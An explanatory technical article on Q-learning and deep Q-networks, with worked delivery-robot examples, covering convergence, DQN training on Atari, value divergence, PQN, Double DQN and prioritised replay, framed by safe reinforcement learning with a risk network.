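# Deep Q-networks and safe reinforcement learning with a risk network

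## Markov decision processes and Q-learning with a table

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates, for each action an agent can take in its current situation, how much reward the agent can expect from then on. The agent, which may be a robot or a program, normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also avoid certain outcomes, such as collisions, while they collect reward and often while they are still learning. One way to build such an agent is to train a second network of the same kind, called a risk network, to estimate how dangerous each action is. The agent then uses both sets of estimates to choose an action.

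Both networks derive from Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The thesis started from a problem in behavioural ecology. Biologists could calculate an animal's best behaviour using dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, but it was implausible that animals did these calculations themselves. Watkins looked for ways an animal might learn the same behaviour from experience. One of these, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action directly. It needs no model of the environment and has to remember situations and actions only briefly.

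### The decision problem

Q-learning applies to a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in a partly random environment. At each step the agent observes the state s, a description of its situation, and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and moves to a new state s′. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′ after taking a in s.

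"Markov" means that these chances, and the average reward, depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Meeting this condition is mostly up to whoever defines the states. If a robot's motor overheats on a long climb, and a hot motor is more likely to stall, the state has to include the motor's temperature.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well things go in the long run, and the usual measure is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

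G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when the process never ends. For example, if no reward exceeds 10, the return cannot exceed 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, called the continuation policy. The same action can have a higher or lower value depending on what the agent does afterwards.

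The return has a structure that makes action values computable. Everything after the first reward is itself a return, counted from the next state and discounted once, so G = r₁ + γG′. Taking averages on both sides gives, for a policy π,

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Qπ(s′, π(s′))

where R(s, a) is the average immediate reward and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads, averaged over the places it might lead to.

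Now suppose that the agent behaves as well as possible from the next step onward. In s′ it will take whichever action has the highest value, so the value of the policy's action in s′ becomes a maximum over actions:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q⋆(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming. It stands for a system of equations, one for each pair of state and action, with Q⋆ on both sides. When γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. Several policies may tie for best, but they all share the same Q⋆. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, point out that an agent that knows these values can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in its current state. It does not need to know the transition probabilities.

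### A delivery robot

A small invented example illustrates the equation. A robot starts at S with a parcel. It can take a short route, on which it sometimes falls, or a long route through a midpoint M, where it can hurry or take care. An episode is one complete run from the start, and it ends when the robot delivers the parcel or falls. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Outcome | Probability | Reward |
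|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | short | delivery | 0.90 | 10 |
| S | short | fall | 0.10 | 0 |
| S | long | arrival at M | 1.00 | 0 |
| M | hurry | delivery | 0.95 | 10 |
| M | hurry | fall | 0.05 | 0 |
| M | care | delivery | 1.00 | 9.2 |

The easiest way to solve the Bellman equation here is to begin at the end. Both actions at M finish the episode, so there is no future to add:

- Q⋆(M, hurry) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5
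- Q⋆(M, care) = 9.2

The short route also finishes the episode. The long route pays nothing by itself and leads to M, where the best action is worth 9.5:

- Q⋆(S, short) = 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 0 = 9.0
- Q⋆(S, long) = 0 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55

The robot that maximises expected return therefore goes short and falls on one trip in ten, although it could have delivered every parcel without a single fall by going long and taking care. That policy is worth 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28 at S. The calculation contains no mistake. A fall costs the robot the delivery it would otherwise have made and nothing else, since the reward has no entry for broken hardware or an injured passer-by. (Whether to put such harm into the reward or to record it in a separate cost signal is a question for later.)

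The preference for the short route is also rather fragile, because it depends on how heavily the extra step of delay is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, the long route would be worth 9.025 and the robot would take it. The robot would still hurry at M, because the choice between 9.5 and 9.2 involves no delay and so does not depend on the discount factor.

### The tabular update

The calculation above used the probabilities in the table of outcomes, which a learning robot does not have. Q-learning instead keeps a table of estimates, with one entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and updates one entry after each step the robot takes. The entries can start at any value, commonly zero. One step of learning goes as follows.

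1. The agent observes the state s and takes an action a.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It looks up the largest entry for s′ and computes a training target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If the episode has ended, there is no future to add and the target is just r.
4. It moves the old entry part of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target. The target is a sampled version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It uses one observed reward and one observed next state instead of averages, and repeated updates average over these samples.

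In this example, α = 0.5 and every table entry starts at 0. On its first trip, the robot chooses short and delivers the parcel. The target is 10, so Q(S, short) moves halfway from 0 to 10 and becomes 5. On its second trip, the robot chooses short again and falls. The target is 0, so the entry moves halfway from 5 to 0 and becomes 2.5. The true value is 9.0, so the estimate is still far off, as expected after two samples of a random outcome. The order of the outcomes also matters. A fall followed by a delivery would have left the entry at 5, because a fixed learning rate gives the latest outcome the most weight.

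The entry for the long route learns differently, because the robot gets no reward on the way to M. Its target is 0.9 times the largest entry at M, and that entry is itself only an estimate. Updating an estimate towards a value that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. Suppose that the robot, starting again from zeros, goes long four times, hurries each time and happens never to fall:

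| Trip | Target for Q(S, long) | Q(S, long) afterwards | Q(M, hurry) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 7.875 | 6.19 | 9.375 |

The first delivery changes nothing at S. On the second trip, the value learned at M reaches the entry for the long route, which lags behind the entry at M from then on. In a task with fifty steps before the reward, the information would have to travel back through fifty entries in this way. Updating like this lets the agent learn after every step without waiting for the end of the episode, but an error in one entry becomes part of the target for the entries before it.

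### Exploration and off-policy learning

A robot that always takes the action with the highest current estimate (the greedy action) can get stuck. If its first short trip succeeds, Q(S, short) is 5 and Q(S, long) is 0. Each later fall on the short route halves its entry but never brings it to zero, so the robot never tries the long route. This does not lower its return in the example. But if the short route succeeded only half the time, it would be worth 5.0 and the long route 8.55, and the robot would still take the short one.

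The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random among all actions with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other 5%. The random choice ignores danger. When the robot picks at random, it is as likely to try a route where it just fell down a staircase as any other, and it has to fall to learn that an action leads to falls.

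The maximum over a′ in the Q-learning target assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next state on, so the values describe greedy behaviour even while the agent explores at random. Suppose that the robot at M keeps choosing to take care in order to explore. As long as the entry for hurrying is 9.5, the target for the long route is still 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. A method that used the action the robot actually took next would have a target of 8.28.

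Singh et al. call an algorithm off-policy if it may update its values using hypothetical actions, meaning actions the agent did not execute, and they give Q-learning as an example. On-policy algorithms learn only from the experience of carrying out some policy. According to Singh et al., the distinction matters in practice because an off-policy method can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. An on-policy method's updates depend heavily on the actions taken, so a convergence proof for it has to specify the exploration in more detail.

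Cliff walking, a standard teaching example, shows a drawback of learning values that don't account for exploratory moves. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step over the edge gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, which is the best path for an agent that never makes a random move. With ε = 0.1, however, the agent makes random moves during training, and occasionally one takes it over the edge. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning that uses the next action actually taken in its target, learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods learn the path along the edge.

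### When the estimates converge

In his 1989 thesis, Watkins argued that Q-learning finds the right values. On his web page *PhD Thesis*, he describes this argument as a sketch of a proof. Watkins and Dayan published the full proof in 1992. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. For each pair, the learning rates used on successive visits must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. Under these conditions, every entry converges to Q⋆ with probability 1.

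The proof uses an imaginary card game. For each step of its experience, the agent writes the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate on a card, and stacks the cards with the latest on top. The bottom card holds the initial table. To play action a in state s, the player goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action and tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. If the player reaches the bottom card, the game ends and the final reward is the initial table's entry for the current state and action.

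For the robot's two short trips, the fall is the top card, and heads (probability one half) pays 0. Tails moves the search down to the delivery, where heads (a quarter overall) pays 10 and tails (another quarter) leads to the bottom card, which pays 0. The expected payment is 2.5, the same as the table entry after the two updates. Watkins and Dayan prove that the table entries always equal the optimal action values of the card game. They then prove that as the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal action values do too.

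The game also helps show what each condition is for. If the learning rates for a pair add up to infinity, the chance of reaching the bottom card shrinks to zero, so the arbitrary initial entry loses all influence. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1, the initial entry would always keep about 29% of the weight. The condition on the squares deals with noise. At a constant rate of 0.5, half the weight is always on the latest outcome, so the estimate for the short route would keep varying around 9.0 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, nearly four times the 0.45 gap between the two routes.

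A rate of 1/2 on the first visit to a pair, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on satisfies both conditions. Humphrys explains that each pair has its own rate because a new sample should count for more when the agent has fewer samples of that pair. Convergence can still be slow. After 100 short trips on this schedule, the typical error in the robot's estimate is about 0.3, which is not much smaller than the difference the robot needs to detect.

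The learning rates for a state-action pair can add up to infinity only if the agent tries that pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition implicit in the theorem. They concede that it may seem strong, but argue that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker one. The requirement is awkward for a robot that can fall, because it must keep trying every action, including the dangerous ones.

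Because rewards are bounded and discounted, what happens in the far future hardly affects a value, so the proof can compare the game with the real environment over a limited number of steps. Watkins and Dayan extend the result to processes without discounting (γ = 1) if they are certain to end eventually, as every delivery run does.

The steps that the agent learns from also need not be consecutive. Watkins and Dayan consider reusing remembered steps, and warn that this biases the values towards the agent's particular sample. If the agent reused the same steps endlessly, it would compute the best behaviour for its recorded experience rather than for the environment.

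The requirement of a table is the one that larger problems fail to meet. A robot that sees through a camera, for example, will hardly ever receive the same image twice, so nearly all the entries in its table would never be updated. But the convergence proof relies on the fact that updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. Watkins and Dayan cite the 1989 thesis for the finding that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

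## How a deep Q-network is trained

A deep Q-network that plays Atari video games takes four grey images as its state, each 84 by 84 pixels. Changing any of the 28,224 pixel values produces a different state. Hardly any state recurs, as with a robot's camera images, so a table of Q-values is of little use.

Most possible images never occur in a game, but the table would be impractical even without them. In lecture slides at the University of Alberta, Machado compares the number of possible images with the number of states in an actual game. An Atari screen has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, so the number of possible images has more than 70,000 digits. Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, has an estimated 10⁹ to 10¹¹ states. At 32 bits per state, listing them could take up to 400 gigabytes, and the agent would still have to learn each entry separately.

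A neural network replaces the table with a formula. Its output Q(s, a; θ) depends on the pixel values and on adjustable numbers, the weights θ, which change during learning. The first deep Q-network had roughly 680,000 weights, far fewer than Breakout has states, so the network has to use each weight for many states. This helps when states are alike, because the network generalises from one to another. If an update lowers the estimate for an image in which the ball is about to miss the paddle, it also lowers the estimate for an image with the ball one pixel further left, even if the agent never met that image.

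However, updating a network's estimate for one state also changes estimates for other states that should stay the same, which doesn't happen in a table. Raising the value of the long route at S may also raise the values at M, because the two inputs have something in common. This problem was known long before deep Q-networks. Parr (2025) recounts in *DQN and Atari Games* that a program named TD-Gammon learned backgammon with a neural network in 1992, and that many researchers spent the next twenty years trying to repeat its success elsewhere. They often ended up with bad policies or weights that went to infinity.

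### The training loop

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The name DQN usually refers to the revised version they published in *Nature* in 2015.

Each step begins with preprocessing the game emulator's colour images, which are 210 by 160 pixels. The program turns them grey, shrinks them to 110 by 84 and crops them to a square around the playing area. It then stacks the last four, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving and so does not satisfy the Markov condition. Parr calls this a partial solution, since four images still leave out anything that happened earlier. Some games draw certain objects, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man, only in every other frame. For these games, the program takes the larger of each pixel's values in two adjacent frames. The agent chooses an action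 only every few frames and repeats it in between.

During training, the program also replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This clipping lets one learning rate work for all the games, even though their scores differ greatly. But it can change which behaviour is best, because large and small rewards of the same sign become equal. In the delivery example, 10 and 9.2 would both become 1. Taking care at M would then be worth 1 and hurrying 0.95, so their order would reverse.

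The network takes the stack of images as input. In the 2013 version, the first layer passes 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels across the images, and the second layer passes 32 filters of 4 by 4 over the result. A third layer combines everything into 256 numbers, and the output layer uses these to compute one value for each action. The games had between 4 and 18 actions. Some earlier designs took the action as a second input, so they had to run the network once for each action. With one output per action, a single forward pass gives the agent all the values to compare.

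The agent chooses actions by the epsilon-greedy rule. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues started with ε = 1 (entirely random play), lowered it evenly to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there.

After the action, the program stores the transition (the state, action, reward, next state, and whether the episode ended) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million transitions. To train the network, the program draws a batch of 32 transitions at random from the buffer rather than using the one it has just observed.

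Mnih and colleagues give several reasons for storing transitions in a buffer and sampling them at random. The network can learn from the same transition many times. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 32 frames in a row carry much less information than 32 frames from different moments. Random sampling also dampens a feedback loop between behaviour and data. If the best current action is to move left, the agent soon collects mostly situations on the left, and the network learns from little else until the preferred action changes. The buffer mixes in situations from older policies. Learning from these requires an off-policy method, which is why the design uses Q-learning.

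For each transition in the batch, the program computes a training target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

or just y = r if the episode ended. This is the target from the tabular update, except that a network now supplies the values of the next state. The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy of the network in training. The 2013 algorithm had no such copy and computed the target with the current weights, so every update also moved the targets. In the 2015 version, the target network stays the same for thousands of steps, and then the program copies the current weights into it.

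The loss measures how far the network's estimate is from the target:

L(θ) = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

Only the output for the action that the agent took enters the loss, because the transition contains no information about the others. The program averages over the batch and changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single transition the step is

θ ← θ + α (y − Q(s, a; θ)) ∇Q(s, a; θ)

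where the gradient ∇Q lists how strongly the output responds to each weight (the factor of 2 from the square disappears into the learning rate α). A table is a special case of this rule, in which the gradient is 1 for the entry in question and 0 for all others. The 2015 version also limits the error y − Q to the range from −1 to 1 in this step. That amounts to using a squared loss for small errors and an absolute loss for large ones, so that a single wild target cannot throw the weights far off.

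### One update in numbers

Suppose a network has trained on the delivery example for a while, and the program draws the transition in which the robot went long from S, received a reward of 0 and arrived at M. At M, the target network's outputs are 8.0 for hurrying and 9.0 for taking care. The current network's output for going long from S is 6.0.

- Target: 0 + 0.9 × 9.0 = 8.1
- Error: 8.1 − 6.0 = 2.1
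- Squared loss: 2.1² = 4.41

Without clipping, the output rises by roughly the learning rate times the error times the squared length of the gradient. For a learning rate of 0.01, an error of 2.1 and a squared length of 20, it rises from 6.0 to about 6.4. Clipping reduces the error used in the step from 2.1 to 1. The output for the short route also changes, although it was not used in the loss, because both outputs depend on the same earlier layers.

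The step treats the target of 8.1 as a fixed number. A program that used the same weights for both terms and differentiated both would also reduce the loss by lowering the target. It would raise the value of going long and lower the value of taking care at M until the two agreed. But the robot's walk from S to M provides no evidence about what happens after M. The estimate at M is closer to the reward and should inform the estimate at S, not the other way round. With a separate target network, the program never changes θ⁻ by gradient. When the same network supplies the target, as in 2013, the programmer has to block the gradient explicitly.

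Leaving out this part of the gradient means that the estimates are not guaranteed to converge. Ordinary neural network training descends the gradient of one fixed loss, so sufficiently small steps reduce that loss. Here the loss changes whenever the targets do, and the update is not the gradient of any fixed quantity.

### The Atari experiments

The 2013 paper tested the method on seven Atari games, using the same network and settings for each. The method outperformed all previous learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Earlier programs had mostly relied on hand-designed features, such as the positions of objects. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes learning joystick actions directly from pixels as a major achievement.

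The *Nature* paper extended the test to 49 games and compared the scores with those of a professional human games tester. To put different games on one scale, it used a normalised score, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives as

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points and the tester earns 1,200, an agent with 950 points gets 75%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games. "Human-level" refers to this threshold, so it includes games in which the agent was still clearly behind the tester. It does not measure how quickly the agent and the tester learned.

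CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning programs, lists several of the 2015 settings in its documentation. Together with those that carried over from 2013, the main ones are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 transitions |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 |
| Steps before learning starts | 50,000 |
| Steps between copies to the target network | 10,000 |
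| Exploration rate ε | from 1 to 0.1 |
| Training length | 50 million steps |

The agent trained on each game for 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Accounts of the experiment often say 50 million frames, but CleanRL points out that this figure counts the agent's steps, each of which lasts four frames.

To find out what the replay buffer and the target network contributed, the *Nature* paper switched each of them off in five games. Parr reproduces the scores:

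| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay raised scores more than the target network did in every game except Seaquest. In Breakout, replay alone raised the score from 3 to 241, while the target network alone raised it only to 10. Adding the target network to replay improved the score in every game, by about a fifth in Enduro and by a factor of three and a half in Seaquest.

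These runs lasted 10 million frames, shorter than the main ones. Each score is the highest average from evaluations at regular intervals, so a run that reached a good score and then collapsed would look as good as a stable one. The group had also chosen its settings by informal search with the full algorithm, partly on three of these same games. The ablation tried three learning rates for each version. The weaker versions might still have done somewhat better with settings chosen for them, but that could hardly explain a gap of 3 to 317.

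A few games remained difficult. *Learning to Play* reports that success across the standard set of 57 games came in 2020, with a system that added a meta-controller for learning in the different games. Parr lists other weaknesses. For example, the agents behave strangely when someone adds irrelevant graphics to the screen, and there is some evidence that they partly memorise their solutions.

### Why the estimates can diverge

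Replay and the target network made training work in practice, but they do not guarantee that it converges. A DQN combines function approximation (the network), bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook calls this combination the deadly triad because the three together can make the estimates grow without bound.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with a tiny example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. There are two states, and the first leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The approximator has a single weight w, and its estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second. With w = 0 both would be exactly right.

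Suppose that w = 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program only updates the first state. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for the second state to 2.16, and therefore the target to 1.944. The target has risen more than the first state's estimate, so the error grows to 0.864. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200. In general, the update is proportional to (2γ − 1)w, so w grows whenever γ is above one half.

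Taking away any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- With a table, the second state has its own entry, which stays put when the first one changes. The first entry then settles at 0.9 times that value.
- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the return that the agent actually observed, which is 0, and w would shrink.
- With on-policy learning, the program would update the second state as often as the agent visits it. In the example the agent usually stays there for several steps, and each of those updates pulls w back towards 0.

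Even if both states are updated equally often, the weight w still grows for any discount factor γ above 5/6. When the agent stays in the second state, an update for that state lowers w in proportion to 4(1 − γ)w. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.4w, while an update for the first state raises w in proportion to 0.8w.

A target network doesn't stop the divergence in this example either, though it does slow it, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. While the copy stays fixed, w can only approach 1.8 times its old value. Then the program copies the weight and the target jumps again. With a second adjustable number in the approximator, the values still shoot up at first but then return to 0.

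"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" measures how often value estimates diverge in practice by training DQN variants on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude, so the paper counts any run with an estimate beyond that bound as "soft divergence".

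No run diverged without bound, meaning that no estimate became too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with replay but no target network, often with estimates that rose above a million and later fell back below 100. The version with both replay and a target network was among the most stable. Part of the difference comes from overestimation, which the next section discusses, because the maximum in the target tends to select estimates that are too high. A version that corrected for this but still bootstrapped on the current network diverged softly in 33% of runs.

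The experiment also varied the strength of each part of the triad. For the runs without a target network, the shares with soft divergence were:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | 53% | 67% |
| Sampling strongly by size of error instead of uniformly | 52% | 77% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable, because a larger network should be closer to a table, with less interference between states. The larger networks were not more stable, but they did earn higher scores.

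Agents with unrealistic value estimates usually played worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the errors roughly preserved the ranking of the actions. An agent that only picks the action with the highest value needs only the ranking to be right. If an estimate must stay below a fixed limit, as in some uses of a risk network, its size must be right too. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the 2015 training, so the study describes early learning better than the later stages.

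Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) later proved, in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, that a target network can make several otherwise divergent algorithms converge. Their proof requires a modified copying rule and a penalty on large weights, and it applies to linear approximators, in which the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. It does not cover a deep network that learns its features from pixels.

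### Training without a replay buffer or a target network

The target network is always out of date, which slows learning. A replay buffer with a million states of 28,224 bytes each takes about 28 gigabytes, which is too much for many graphics processors (GPUs), where simulators increasingly run alongside the network. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024, revised 2025), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues therefore removed both the target network and the buffer, and named the resulting algorithm PQN, for parallelised Q-network.

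PQN replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the environment that run at once. Each copy is at a different point in the game, so a batch from all of them contains varied situations without storing old ones. The program keeps only the last few steps from each copy, trains on them and discards them. These steps come from the current policy rather than a mixture of old ones, which makes learning less off-policy. Learning is still somewhat off-policy because the agents explore at random, while the targets are calculated for greedy behaviour.

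PQN replaces the target network with LayerNorm, which normalises the outputs of a hidden layer. For each input, LayerNorm subtracts the average of these outputs and divides by their spread. In the form that Gallici and colleagues analyse, the resulting vector has a length of at most 1, however large the earlier weights are.

The two-state example shows roughly why this helps. Let b be how much the current state's estimate changes per unit change in the weight, and let a be the same quantity for the next state's estimate. An update then pushes the weight outward in proportion to γab − b², which is 0.8 in the example, where a = 2 and b = 1. If a can never exceed 1, the push can never exceed γ²/4, or about 0.2, whatever states the program samples. A small penalty on the last layer's weights can cancel a push of this size. Gallici and colleagues prove a result of this kind for networks with a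 sufficiently wide hidden layer. In Baird's counterexample, a decision problem built to make such methods diverge, LayerNorm and the penalty together kept the estimates stable, with most of the effect coming from LayerNorm. They did not use the penalty in any of their other experiments.

The proof shows only that the weights converge, meaning that they stop changing on average, and the values at that point may still be wrong. It also assumes that the functions between the layers are smooth. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds on PQN, describes PQN's network as applying LayerNorm before a ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect stability in the networks people actually use, but the evidence that they are stable is experimental.

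PQN also bootstraps less, because its targets mix the estimate at the next state with the rewards that followed. This mix is called the λ-return. Suppose the robot goes long, hurries and delivers the parcel, while the highest estimate at M is still 5. The one-step target for going long is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With 65% of the weight on the observed reward, the target is 0.9 × (0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5) = 7.4, so the target at S immediately reflects most of the delivery reward. In a test on ten Atari games, 65% worked best and was significantly better than pure one-step targets. However, these targets also include the results of exploratory actions, so they no longer describe purely greedy behaviour.

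On the ten games, PQN trained in about one hour. PPO, a popular method that trains a policy directly alongside value estimates, needed two and a half hours and scored lower. On the full set of 57 games, PQN reached human level in 40. After another 100 million frames, it matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate extension of DQN that takes around three days per game. PQN did poorly mainly on games that are hard to explore, which suggests that epsilon-greedy exploration was the bottleneck. The Atari results are based on three runs per game.

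Gallici and colleagues also put a buffer of a million transitions back into PQN. The final performance was the same, but training took about six times as long. Removing replay was disastrous in the 2015 ablation, but there nothing took the buffer's place, and the network learned from one game at a time, frame after frame. The network seems to need varied data, and a buffer is one way to provide it.

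PQN can run with a single environment, but it learns better and faster with many. Parallel copies are easy to arrange in a simulator and expensive with physical robots. PQN also discards each transition after a few updates. If a robot falls once in ten thousand steps, a replay buffer can let the network keep training on that fall long afterwards.

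## Later changes to the deep Q-network

Most successors of the deep Q-network keep the 2015 training loop and change one part. They change the training target, the loss, how transitions are sampled from the replay buffer, or the network's layers. Researchers have mostly tested these changes on the same Atari games.

### Overestimation and Double DQN

The training target includes the highest estimate of any action's value at the next state. While the network is learning, all its estimates contain errors, and the highest one is likely to be too high.

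Suppose that four actions are each truly worth 5, and that the network estimates them at 4.2, 5.7, 4.9 and 5.2. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is 0.7 too high. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, they divide that interval into five gaps with an average length of 0.4. The largest error is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on average, and the maximum estimate is too high by that amount. For m actions the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which grows with m.

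Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that the highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent or random. If the estimates for m equally good actions average to the true value and have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example, C is 0.295, so the excess is at least 0.31.

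Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. If every state in a long task had four equally good actions and errors of this size, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the excess in the targets would build up to 5.4. It would stop growing there because 0.9 × (5.4 + 0.6) = 5.4. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, so the agent comes to prefer some actions for no good reason. If all values rose equally, the excess would do no harm.

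The remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and estimate its value with another. Suppose a second, independent set for the four actions is 5.1, 4.6, 5.3 and 5.0. The second action has the highest estimate in the first set, so it is chosen, and its estimate in the second set is 4.6. Another independent set might give a value that is too high, but the average over such sets is 5, because their errors don't affect the choice.

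Tabular Double Q-learning, published in 2010, keeps two tables for this purpose. Double DQN uses the two networks that a DQN already has:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network estimates its value, whereas in an ordinary DQN the target network does both. In the earlier example, the target network's outputs at M were 8.0 for hurrying and 9.0 for taking care, so DQN's target for going long was 0.9 × 9.0 = 8.1. If the current network's output at M is slightly higher for hurrying, Double DQN's target is 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2.

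Separating the two steps can also make a target too low. If the choosing network wrongly prefers care at M, a perfectly accurate second network values the state at 9.2, although hurrying is worth 9.5. (A risk network that assumes the safest next action takes a minimum, so its bias runs the other way and makes danger look smaller.)

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the value estimates with the returns the trained agents actually earned on six Atari games, with six runs each. DQN's estimates ended up consistently too high. In two games they were extremely high, and the scores in those games dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns, and its learning was more stable.

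Some overestimation remains, because the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) therefore trained two Q-functions as separate output layers on a shared network. Each learns from its own batches and supplies the values for the other's targets. The method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 games, but trained about 11% more slowly.

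### Multi-step targets and prioritised replay

A multi-step target adds up several observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′; θ⁻)

where sₙ is the state after n steps. If the robot goes long, hurries and delivers, the two-step target for going long is 0.9 × 10 = 9, with no estimate in it. As with PQN's λ-return, information about the reward reaches S at once. The price is noise. With correct estimates at M, the one-step target is always 8.55, while the two-step target is 9 after a delivery and 0 after a fall. It also includes the effects of exploratory actions and, with a replay buffer, of outdated policies.

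Prioritised replay changes which transitions the program draws from the buffer. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, sample transitions more often when the network's last error on them was large. The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

where the priority pᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant, and α sets how strongly the priorities count. With α = 0 all transitions are equally likely. New transitions get the highest priority so that each is used at least once.

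For example, a buffer might hold 100 transitions, of which 99 have an error of 0.1 and one, a fall, has an error of 9. Uniform sampling draws the fall 1% of the time. With α = 0.6, one of the settings that Schaul and colleagues chose, the program draws it about 13% of the time, roughly fifteen times as often as any other transition.

Left uncorrected, this would distort the estimates. When the value of the short route is at its true level of 9.0, each delivery has an error of 1 and each fall an error of 9. With α = 1 the program would draw falls half the time, although they make up a tenth of the trips, and the estimate would settle at 7.5. To compensate, the program multiplies each update by a weight

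wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and divides all weights by the largest one. With β = 1 the correction is complete, so the fall in the example counts one fifteenth as much each time it is drawn. The network then takes many small steps on the fall instead of a few large ones, which suits a network whose gradient is reliable only for small changes. Schaul and colleagues start β at about 0.4 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, on the assumption that a small bias does little harm while the policy and the targets are still changing.

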